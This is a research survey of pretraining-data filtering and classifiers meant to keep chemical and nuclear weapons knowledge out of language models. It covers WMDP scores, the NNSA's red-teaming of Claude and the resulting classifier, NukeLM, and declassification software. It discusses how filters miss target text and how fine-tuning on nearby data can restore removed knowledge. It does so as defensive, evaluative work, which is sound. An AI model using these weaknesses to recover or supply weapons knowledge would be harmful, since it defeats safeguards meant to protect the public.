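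Chen and colleagues also tried adding a second classifier. Name matching made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents containing the names. Adding the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the filter worse, even though Sonnet had done best on the test documents. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic test documents, and that a classifier learns a subtle notion of harm better from labelled examples than from written instructions.

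A second step that reviews only the documents flagged by the first can return some to the training data but can't flag more, so lower recall is unsurprising. Lower recall wouldn't explain why the filtered model scored above the unfiltered one, which may be due to noise or the replacement documents. In either case, the filter's results on the test documents didn't predict the model's score. This matters for chemistry, where it is especially hard to write instructions that separate harmful from harmless text, and for nuclear weapons, where a developer may have only synthetic documents to test with.

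### How much of the result is about chemistry

Anthropic's filter targeted CBRN text, but WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, so the model's score would not show how much nuclear text the filter removed.

Chen and colleagues report chemistry results only in combination with biology. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. If they pooled these, biology made up three quarters of the score, and a 3.8-point fall in biology with no change in chemistry would have produced the whole 2.9-point drop. Chemistry may well have fallen too, but the published figures don't show whether it did. The 0.4-point margins seem too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, which is more than a point with about 1,700 questions. They probably describe variation between repeated runs.

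The harmful documents used to compare the classifiers also came from WMDP questions, so the researchers chose a classifier partly for its skill at recognising answers to WMDP questions and then tested the trained model on WMDP questions. A filter chosen this way might do less well on hazardous knowledge that the benchmark's writers left out, including whatever they considered too dangerous to publish. The overlap makes the experiment a favourable test, though it didn't guarantee success, as the prompted classifier showed.

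The tests for collateral loss could also miss damage to individual subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, which they scored together. Steady performance in biology could hide a drop in chemistry, which seems more likely to suffer because so much of it resembles the material being filtered. Physics made up only a few of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a filter that removed a good deal of reactor physics could have passed every one of these tests.

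### What carries over from biology

O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology content but measured the effects more thoroughly. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions, only slightly better than the 46% that comes from always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

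Part of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points in Anthropic's result may also come from patterns in how the answers are written, which no CBRN filter would remove. If so, the filter removed more than a third of the model's real CBRN knowledge.

The filtering method in *Deep Ignorance*, a fast check against a list of terms followed by a classifier, should carry over to chemistry because it would work on any subject. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. But O'Brien and colleagues had a language model draw up the list from WMDP's biology papers, and a team filtering chemistry would probably have to assemble its own collection of papers. In one filtered run, they also replaced removed documents with ones that the term list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. That only helps in chemistry if the classifier can tell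 harmless chemistry from the chemistry it is meant to remove.

Resistance to fine-tuning is harder to extrapolate. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 300 million tokens of text close to the target and, separately, on encyclopaedia articles, which restored none of the biology knowledge. They didn't test ordinary science text, which would fall somewhere in between. For example, a chemical company might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own laboratory reports. These are harmless, but they might bring the model closer to weapons knowledge than encyclopaedia articles would.

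*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that filtering was easy to reverse, even though the researchers chose what to remove by species, with manual corrections, which should give much cleaner labels than a classifier can give for prose. This may be because all proteins share general patterns, so a model that has learned them from permitted proteins can learn the excluded ones more easily. Records of chemical reactions also follow general patterns, and a chemistry model might learn missing ones just as easily.

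*Beyond Data Filtering* compared two filters in a Wikipedia experiment on a model with 254 million parameters. The weaker filter removed biology articles, and the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Relearning biology took 85 million tokens after the weaker filter and 92 million after the stricter one. Keeping the related subjects in the training data therefore reduced the tokens needed by only about 8%.

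Removing only biology articles made the model worse at neighbouring subjects than an unfiltered model, even though its training data included all the articles on those subjects. The model trained with the stricter filter, which removed the neighbouring subjects too, did far worse on them. A chemical filter that made no labelling mistakes could similarly make a model worse at pharmacology or materials science, even if it kept all the articles on them.

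O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise facts that few documents contain, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. In earlier studies, removing toxic text didn't reliably make models safer, and some filtered models were easier to trick. A chemistry filter has to deal with both precise facts, such as the properties of a particular agent, and abilities closer to general skills, such as planning an unfamiliar reaction.

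### Medicine as a stand-in

To filter single tokens, Rathi and Radford first labeled each one as medical or not. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and had Claude models describe the features and pick out those about medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They then trained a smaller classifier to predict the labels, because running the autoencoder over a whole corpus would have taken too much computing power.

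Researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical content. The most effective filter replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The researchers measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the filtered model. When whole documents were removed instead, it was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

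The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine, though filtering tokens slightly reduced their ability in biology. Their answers to patients' questions were often fluent but wrong. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. If a chemical filter removed too much toxicology, the resulting model could give similar answers about poisons, and a person asking what to do after a spill might not notice the mistake.

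The 7,000-fold slowdown came from removing an entire subject, medicine, which left the model to predict medical text from general English and some biology. A chemical filter should remove only weapons chemistry, so the model could still draw on the rest of chemistry and the slowdown would probably be much smaller. It may be smaller still for physics, because a capable model can calculate some of what it hasn't read.

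Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random and found that, when a classifier made few errors, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They had hundreds of medical features to work with and acknowledge that a harder subject might not have enough. They also relied on labelling models far more capable than the ones they trained. Checking even a very capable model against expert labels on nuclear weapons would run into secrecy law.

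One proposed remedy for a poor classifier is to lower the threshold and train a larger model. The lower threshold removes nearly all the target text and much of the neighbouring text, but a large model can still learn the neighbouring subject if plenty of text about it remains. This may well work for organic chemistry, which has a very large ordinary literature. The literature on engineering enrichment and reprocessing plants is much smaller, and a low threshold might remove almost everything that fuel companies and inspectors need.

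It is also unclear whether the scaling result holds for larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for experiments on models with more than seven billion.

After a short round of training to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had been filtered by removing whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The models trained with only individual tokens filtered out didn't have this problem. If the same thing happened in chemistry, a developer that filtered whole documents and then added refusal training might end up with a model that refuses many harmless requests.

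### A run that left out nuclear physics

One later experiment did treat nuclear text as a separate subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) wanted to build a model whose developer could switch off a subject for some users. They gave each of four subjects its own small module, which the developer could remove after training. To judge the method, they also trained models on data with those subjects filtered out.

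The researchers tested filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. The nuclear text came from the Department of Energy's public research repository and a preprint archive. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text. The researchers trained five filtered models with 800 million parameters. The training data for four of them included one subject each, and the data for the fifth included none, so four of the five were trained without the nuclear text.

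Roland and colleagues scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to predict the text equally well. A ratio of 1 means that filtering caused no loss. The filtered models averaged 0.99 on general text but scored much lower on the removed subjects. Further runs removed nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language together, using models of up to five billion parameters, and the gap widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models predict specialist text mostly through general skill with language, while larger ones learn more from the specialist text itself.

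This finding, from data that includes nuclear physics, supports Rathi and Radford's scaling result. But the main results are averaged across the removed subjects, so the results for nuclear physics could be quite different from those for the programming language. The nuclear text was also open civil research, which a weapons filter should mostly keep. Predicting the next word of a physics paper depends partly on knowing the field's vocabulary, and a model can predict those words badly and still solve physics problems. The researchers also sorted the text by its source rather than with a classifier.

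Another test by Roland and colleagues is more useful for nuclear weapons, where reliable labels are hard to get. They removed the labels from half the training text, so that a filter would let half the target text through. The filtered model then reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, so it had lost very little. The model with removable modules reached 0.60, because the unlabelled text still mainly trained the module for its subject. This suggests that a nuclear filter that misses half its target may be hardly worth running, and that a developer with poor labels might do better with modules. Roland and colleagues add that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

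### The missing experiment

As of autumn 2026, no published experiment appears to have filtered chemical weapons text or nuclear weapons text separately and measured the effect on a trained model. One of the newest filtering studies, by Glarou and Jaggi, again used medicine as the stand-in.

Researchers could still answer most of the open questions by filtering a harmless topic with the right structure. Synthetic dyes would be a closer match than medicine, which is a whole subject, because a chemical filter targets one kind of information about certain substances. Researchers could remove text on how to manufacture one family of dyes and keep everything about their colours, uses, toxicity and history, along with the rest of organic chemistry. As a stand-in for nuclear engineering, they could remove detailed text on building MRI scanners, which use the physics of atomic nuclei, and keep the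 physics and the medical uses. Specialists could label documents openly and publish the test questions.

The researchers would first remove every document that mentions the dyes, so that they know exactly what the corpus contains. They would then add back a collection that chemists had labelled, and train four models.

| Training text | What the model would show |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the whole labelled collection | How much a model normally learns about making the dyes |
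| The same, minus what a classifier flags | What a realistic filter achieves |
| The same, minus every document the chemists labelled as manufacture | What a perfect filter achieves |
| The same, minus an equal amount of randomly chosen chemistry | Whether the loss comes from the target text or from having less chemistry |

The model trained with the perfect filter matters most. If it could still explain how to make the dyes, it would have worked that out from ordinary chemistry, and better classifiers would not help. If it couldn't, but the model trained with the realistic filter could, the developer would know that better labels are worth paying for.

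The experiments should also vary how rare the target text is. By adding back more or fewer documents, the researchers could make it as common as medical text or as rare as weapons text probably is. The unfiltered model may learn almost nothing from text that rare, and filtering would then cause only collateral loss.

The size of the test matters too. Suppose that two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of *d* in accuracy, by the usual statistical standard, a test needs about

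*n* = 7.84 × 0.2 / *d*²

questions. A drop of 2.9 points, like Anthropic's, needs about 1,900, more than four times as many as WMDP's chemistry part contains. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins of 4.2 to 4.6 points on either side of its chemistry scores for the same reason. A stronger model makes the job easier. If the unfiltered model scores 50%, a loss of a third of its advantage over guessing is 8.3 points, and about 230 questions would be enough.

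The researchers should fix the threshold before seeing any results and report collateral loss separately for organic chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and chemical engineering. The scanner version would need separate scores for nuclear physics, reactor engineering and radiation protection. Afterwards they should fine-tune the filtered models on ordinary chemistry that doesn't mention the dyes, to find out whether a company's routine use of its own documents would bring the knowledge back.

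A university could run a small version of the four-model experiment, since Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on eight processors. The experiment would also need repeating at about the model size O'Brien and colleagues used, because a small model may be too weak at chemistry to work anything out. Anthropic could contribute with less work by publishing separate chemistry and biology scores for the models it has already trained.

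## Classifiers that recognise nuclear text

The hardest part of building a nuclear filter is finding someone to check the classifier's decisions, because secrecy rules limit what cleared experts may say. Experiments with dyes or medical text avoid this problem, and Anthropic has partly solved it for a tool that monitors conversations with Claude. Older software also recognises nuclear text, some of it to sort scientific papers and some to find secrets in government files.

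### Anthropic's classifier

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began "red teaming" Claude, or trying to make it give dangerous answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the testers worked in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading model in one before.

After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier but couldn't easily test it, because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and the company had to protect its users' conversations. The company therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, some concerning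 and some harmless. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary results from August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly.

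### What 300 prompts can establish

Anthropic published only percentages, but they are enough to estimate how many prompts of each kind the test contained. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that were labelled wrongly are the same prompts as the 5.2% of concerning ones that the classifier missed. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, the share of prompts that were concerning. A test of 300 prompts would therefore have contained roughly 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 others.

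| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

About 80 harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false positive rate were 3.7%, the classifier would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them, because (1 − 0.037)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3.7%. Anthropic takes it to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is more than the test can support. The detection rate is more certain because there were more concerning prompts. The true figure for prompts like these is probably between 91% and 97%.

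The test may also have been easy. The indicators and the example prompts both came from the NNSA, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

A company that monitors conversations can tolerate a false positive rate of 3.7%, since it can review whatever the classifier flags. The effect on a corpus would depend on which documents were wrongly flagged. The Department of Energy's public research database gives some idea of the size of the civil nuclear literature. It held nearly two million abstracts in 2018, and Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) counted 23,268 related to the nuclear fuel cycle in a labelled sample of 198,564 in *NUKELM*. If the same share holds throughout, the database has about 230,000 such abstracts, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of them would remove roughly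 8,500.

A weapons classifier would probably make most of its mistakes on enrichment and reprocessing. If those subjects made up a twentieth of the fuel-cycle abstracts and all 8,500 wrongly removed abstracts were about them, the filter would remove about three quarters of the database's abstracts on them. The same loss spread evenly over the field would hardly matter.

A developer could check whether the classifier's false-positive rate is low enough by testing it on more harmless documents. In the hypothetical billion-document corpus, at least half the removals would be correct only if the filter wrongly removed no more than about one harmless document in 100,000. To establish a rate that low, the developer would need to run the classifier on about 300,000 harmless documents with no false positives. This test is feasible because harmless nuclear text is plentiful and mostly unclassified.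 It would not measure recall, which requires testing on dangerous documents.

### Conversations and documents

Anthropic's classifier classifies conversations, which contain some evidence of what the user wants. It isn't clear that any of its scores would carry over to a filter for training documents, because a document contains no evidence about its readers.

Even with that advantage, the classifier made mistakes on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these errors by having a model summarise several flagged conversations together, which gave it more context. A training-data filter would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the web contains a lot of journalism about nuclear crises. It could similarly judge a flagged page together with other pages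 from the same website, which would quickly identify a newspaper.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red teamers, who did not know it was running. These prompts probably resemble the synthetic ones from the test, so this is only modest evidence that the classifier would catch someone trying to hide their purpose.

The list of indicators might be more useful to a filter than the classifier itself. A developer could have a language model write down the question that each suspicious document answers, then check that question against the list. This would take too much computation for a whole corpus, but it could work as a second stage after a fast search for nuclear vocabulary. The second stage might not help, though, since adding a large model with a written definition of harm made Chen and colleagues' filter worse.

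A nuclear classifier also depends on continued government help. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI*). A week later Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) drew attention to Anthropic's joint work with the NNSA on the classifier. It is unclear whether that work has continued. Anthropic had said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, so another developer could take it up but would need its own arrangement with the NNSA.

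### NukeLM

NukeLM (2021) is an earlier attempt to recognise nuclear documents rather than conversations. Burke and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, continued training RoBERTa, an existing language model, on about 1.5 million abstracts from the Department of Energy's database. They then trained it to classify abstracts by whether they concerned the nuclear fuel cycle. They hoped to help bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency sort through scientific papers for signs that a country was acquiring nuclear technology.

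The labels came from the database's subject categories. Burke and colleagues compared these categories with an agency outline of the routes to weapons material and counted nine as related to the fuel cycle. On this task NukeLM had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.80, 0.77 and 0.79 for the version of RoBERTa without the extra training.

| | NukeLM's result |
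|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle abstracts it missed | About 1 in 5 |
| Flagged abstracts that were on something else | About 1 in 6 |
| Other abstracts it wrongly flagged (calculated from the published scores) | About 1 in 45 |

Some of these errors may be faults in the labels. Burke and colleagues used only the first category when an abstract had several, so a paper on reactor steel filed first under materials science would be labelled unrelated to nuclear topics.

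NukeLM would do nearly the reverse of what a developer wants from a weapons filter. Its nine categories include nuclear physics and radioactive waste management, but the category for military technology and weaponry counts as unrelated, so it would remove physics papers and keep weapons papers. NukeLM identifies a text's subject, which doesn't show whether the text is hazardous. Burke and colleagues make a similar point about states, noting that using nuclear technology is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

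The extra training changed how the model represented the abstracts internally. In a sample of 1,000, the fuel-cycle papers formed two groups, one about nuclear facilities and one about nuclear physics, which is the distinction a nuclear filter needs to make. Burke and colleagues checked this only by inspecting the groups, but it suggests that a better classifier could separate the two subjects by their vocabulary.

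Neither NukeLM nor plain RoBERTa performed well when trained on only 754 labelled abstracts. A developer that persuaded cleared experts to label real weapons documents might get only a few hundred labels. Newer models learn from fewer examples, so this is probably less of a problem now than in 2021.

A model like NukeLM could serve as the first stage of a filter, selecting nuclear text for a second classifier to classify further. Any target text the first stage missed would never reach the second. If the first stage caught 80% of the target text and the second caught 94.8% of that, overall recall would be about 76%. To raise recall, a developer would have to lower the first stage's threshold considerably, which would send many more harmless documents to the second stage.

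### Software that looks for secrets

The officials who decide what is classified have the best labels, and the Department of Energy has paid for software to help them since the 1990s. DPRC's *Performance Report* (1996) describes a prototype for redacting documents that a centre at George Washington University had built with the department's money and was testing. Two years later, a study for the department concluded that using artificial intelligence in classification reviews would need more research, according to Nextgov's *DOE designs system for secret documents* (1998).

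The best-documented program is Ferret, which the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee developed around 2000. Mason, in *Ferrets and Topic Maps*, explains how it works with an invented set of secrecy rules for cars. Under these rules, anyone may mention that electronic fuel injection exists, but the fact that a particular model has it is secret. A driver writes that he got more power from his car, which he names, by reprogramming the injector timing. He never mentions electronic fuel injection, but Ferret works it out:

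1. "Injector" implies fuel injection.
2. "Reprogramming" implies that a computer controls the engine.
3. Fuel injection and an engine computer together imply electronic fuel injection.
4. The sentence also names a model of car, so the rule about particular models applies, and Ferret marks the sentence as secret.

The real version contained about 1,600 concepts expressed in 5,400 terms, with some 2,100 implications connecting them and 800 classification rules. Most rules needed two or more concepts to appear near each other. It processed over 2,000 words a second on an ordinary computer, highlighted suspect passages and showed which rule each might break to a reviewer, who made the decision. By 2005 the technology was checking draft e-mails for classified information, according to Route Fifty's *Weapons agency finds answers with topic maps* (2005).

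Ferret handles combinations better than a keyword filter, and it gives a reason for each flag, which a developer could use to find and correct bad rules. It could do this because Mason's team knew the plant's products, buildings and code names. An outside developer would lack that knowledge, and a rule base containing it would be far too sensitive to share.

Mason gives no error rates, and none for this kind of software on nuclear text appear to be public, but there are some for diplomatic files. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Their algorithms could find 90% of the classified cables with a false positive rate below 11%. More recently, the State Department trained a model on years of its own declassification decisions, and an official told Federal News Network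 it was 97% as accurate as human reviewers. That figure is little help in estimating how many secrets the model would miss, because a model can agree with reviewers on nearly every document and still miss the few sensitive ones.

False-alarm rates like these would be far too high for a search for nuclear secrets. *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (FAS, 2006) reports that in 2006 reviewers checked over 2.5 million pages that the government had already declassified and found nine that should have stayed secret. Software that caught 90% of classified pages and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest would probably have found eight of the nine, along with about 275,000 harmless pages. Reviewers could still use it to skip almost nine tenths of the reading, but a filter without reviewers would delete the 275,000 harmless pages.

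Officials don't expect software to replace human reviewers. In a presentation on declassification software for the Defense Department, ARLIS (2024), a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, stated that technology "will never supplant humans". One difficulty is that the same word can be sensitive in one document and trivial in another. Federal News Network quotes a speaker at a 2024 meeting on the subject who contrasted a "kiloton of grain" in a farming document with a kiloton in a document about weapons. Newer language models handle such context much better than keyword software does. They can't remove disagreement among officials about what is classified, and a classifier trained on inconsistent labels will learn the inconsistency. Souza and colleagues call for research into how consistently officials agree.

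### Whether there is anything to guard

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, thinks Anthropic's classifier is largely for show, and calls the company's promise a magic trick and security theatre. According to the institute's summary, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has no purpose.

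Her premise is probably close to the truth, apart from the occasional accidental release, but it is weak support for the conclusion that a model can't produce anything sensitive. Mason explains that most facts about the materials used at Y-12 are in ordinary chemistry and physics textbooks, and that some unclassified facts become classified when someone combines them. The Nth Country physicists worked this way, and a model trained on the open literature can do some of the same work when a user asks.

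The main disagreement is over how much a model can help with nuclear weapons, and outsiders can't settle it. Anthropic's account of the NNSA's tests gives no results, presumably to keep them secret. The NNSA later helped build a classifier, which suggests that it saw some risk, but it may have done so only as a precaution.

Khlaaf's argument is a stronger objection to a nuclear filter than to the classifier she was criticising. If the corpus contains almost no secrets, a filter has almost nothing to remove, and the model can still combine the public facts. A classifier applied to conversations can at least check the combined answer, as long as the developer runs the model.

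## Benchmarks for chemical knowledge, and their absence for nuclear weapons

To find out whether a filter worked, a developer has to test the trained model, with one set of questions on the knowledge the filter should have removed and another on the neighbouring knowledge it should have kept. The number of documents removed and the classifier's accuracy don't measure the model's knowledge, because the model may have learned the target knowledge from documents the filter missed or inferred it from ordinary chemistry. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the classifier that did best on test documents made the filter worse.

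A test of dangerous knowledge is difficult to publish because its answer key would help a weapon maker. Researchers therefore rely on proxy benchmarks, which test less dangerous knowledge. One example is WMDP, whose chemistry section is WMDP-Chem.

### What WMDP-Chem asks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants wrote the test. They first set out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote four-choice questions that the attacker might need answered. For chemistry, they considered five stages: obtaining materials, making the product, purifying and checking it, transporting it, and using it. The current release has 408 chemistry questions, but the paper's breakdown is for a version with 412. The last column of the table is a judgement based on who else needs the knowledge.

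| Category | Questions | Should a careful chemical weapons filter remove this knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of the substances | 130 | Mostly not |
| Making them | 78 | Yes |
| Obtaining materials | 41 | Yes |
| Purification | 20 | Yes |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | Partly, since treaty inspectors need similar knowledge |
| Use as a weapon | 65 | Yes |
| Avoiding detection | 15 | Yes |
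| Miscellaneous, including emergency response | 42 | Partly |

The test also includes questions about explosives, though Li and colleagues don't say how many. A filter that targets only toxic chemicals will probably leave the model able to answer them.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Li and colleagues dropped every question that an expert considered sensitive, then had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Outside lawyers helped them check the set against export rules for military and dual-use technology.

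### What a falling score means

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of danger: general science, which they want models to keep; a middle level, from which they took WMDP's questions; and the most dangerous material, which they consider too sensitive to publish. Subjects such as synthesis and procurement include questions that vary widely in danger, so for chemistry they collected questions near the boundary of the sensitive material.

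This makes WMDP-Chem an awkward test of a precise filter. A filter that removed only the most dangerous text and kept everything the question writers thought safe to publish would have done its job, but the model's score would hardly change. A large fall in the score means that the filter also removed material they thought safe. Li and colleagues intended developers to remove that material, and the loss may be worth accepting, but developers can't tell from the score alone whether a filter was very precise or did nothing.

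A developer also shouldn't aim for the 25% that a model would get by guessing. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 75% in every category, and a filter removes all the relevant knowledge except general knowledge of the substances and the miscellaneous category, which together make up 172 of the 412 questions. The model still scores 75% on those and guesses on the other 240, so its overall score is about 46%. To lower the score to 25%, the developer would also have to remove a good deal of toxicology and emergency response. Even a model with none of the relevant knowledge may score above 25% if, as in biology, the wording of the options gives some answers away.

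Scores for each category would be more informative than a single total, but the categories are small. A score of 75% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points on the 78 questions about making the substances, and 19 points on the 20 questions about purification.

Li and colleagues checked whether the proxy works for biology. They tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both times, the models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. This is good evidence that removing the knowledge that WMDP tests also removes more dangerous biological knowledge. They report no such check for chemistry, where the relationship could be different because a model can work out more from general principles.

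They also caution that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a real plan.

### Why chemistry stayed in the models

Li and colleagues used their own unlearning method to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but not chemistry knowledge, from two models. They considered WMDP-Chem useful for measuring hazard, but were less certain that the benefits of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities.

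Their biology results show why they might worry. All scores below are percentages, and the last three rows come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | After | Yi-34B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
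| MMLU overall | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

The method removed hazardous biology knowledge and mostly spared college biology, but it also reduced accuracy on virology, the closest harmless subject, to about the level of guessing. In chemistry, the closest harmless subjects include industrial synthesis, pesticide research and pharmacology, which have far more users than virology.

The chemistry scores fell by about four points in both models, although nobody had tried to remove chemical knowledge. General damage to the models may explain much of this, especially in Yi-34B, whose overall MMLU score fell by almost the same amount. A small fall on WMDP-Chem after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filtering worked, unless the developer also shows that the model kept its ordinary chemistry knowledge.

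The decision not to unlearn chemical knowledge matters for filtering because filtering is harder to undo. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. A developer that filters before training would have to train a second model to do the same. Unlearning takes little compute and leaves the original model intact, so if the benefit was too uncertain to justify unlearning, filtering needs a stronger justification.

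The virology result, however, may reflect this unlearning method more than knowledge removal in general. Li and colleagues used general encyclopaedia text to specify what the method should preserve, so nothing specifically protected virology. A filter that removes individual passages can leave the rest of a subject in the corpus. Their caution is a reason to measure collateral loss in chemistry carefully, but it leaves open whether a good chemical filter is possible.

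### Scores from 2026

Two developers of open-weight models published WMDP-Chem scores in 2026. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores for Code World Model, which Meta built for programming, and three other models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam, the company's first model, with a range of other open-weight models.

| Model | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
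| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% ± 4.2 | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% ± 4.3 | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% ± 4.6 | Meta |
| Code World Model | 64.6% ± 4.5 | Meta |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.5% | Reflection AI |
| Kimi K3 | 77.0% | Reflection AI |
| Beam | 62.4% | Reflection AI |

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Meta let the models write out their answers, after reasoning where they could. Reflection measured which of the four answer letters each model gave the highest probability as its next word, without letting it reason first. Li and colleagues used Reflection's method in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 59.7%, so the best open-weight models now seem to have considerably more of this knowledge than GPT-4 did.

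The difference in method could help someone test a filter. A model has to rely mostly on stored knowledge when it picks an answer letter immediately, but it can also work things out if it reasons first. If a filtered model scored poorly when answering immediately but well after reasoning, the filter probably removed facts that the model could reconstruct. Neither report allows this comparison for a single model.

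OpenAI says that it filtered weapons text from the training data of gpt-oss-120b, yet the model scored only 3.2 points below Llama 4 Maverick. The test can't measure this gap precisely enough to show that the filter failed. If the two scores' margins of error are independent, gpt-oss-120b could be anywhere from about nine points worse than Llama 4 Maverick to three points better. The model also refused 1.7% of the questions, or about seven, which might have lowered its score by about a point.

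The filter's effect is the difference between gpt-oss-120b and the same model trained without the filter, so even a precise gap with Llama 4 Maverick wouldn't measure it. The filter removed a lot if the unfiltered model would have scored 85%, but nothing that WMDP-Chem measures if it would have scored 73%. Llama 4 Maverick is a poor substitute for that model because another company built it from different data. Meta also ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, which Llama 4 Maverick lacks, so better reasoning could have hidden a loss of stored facts. The filter might also have targeted only text more dangerous than anything in WMDP, so it could have succeeded despite a high score.

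The lower scores are just as hard to interpret. Code World Model probably knows less chemistry because Meta made it for programming. Beam scored 62.4%, but Reflection doesn't mention chemical weapons in its account of the safety filtering it did before training. Someone who saw only the scores might guess that Beam was filtered and gpt-oss-120b wasn't.

An outsider could do slightly better by plotting many models' WMDP-Chem scores against their scores on ordinary chemistry. A filtered model should fall below the trend. This would correct for differences in general chemistry ability, but the outsider still couldn't distinguish a filter from anything else that made a model unusually weak on this material. Only the developer can isolate the filter's effect by training the same model with and without it.

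Chemistry also gets much less testing than biology. Reflection used seven automated benchmarks for biological weapons and ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Its only benchmark for chemical weapons was WMDP-Chem, though it also drew on an outside evaluation. Meta also used several biology tests but only WMDP-Chem for chemistry. Several of the biology tests include scores from human experts, which show, for example, that Beam outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Neither company gives a human score for WMDP-Chem, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 62% or 78% is closer to that of a chemistry student or a specialist.

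### Measuring what a nuclear filter takes away

Meta and Reflection assessed their models for chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks, but neither reported testing for nuclear risks. WMDP has no nuclear section that an open-weight developer could use to show that it had successfully filtered nuclear text.

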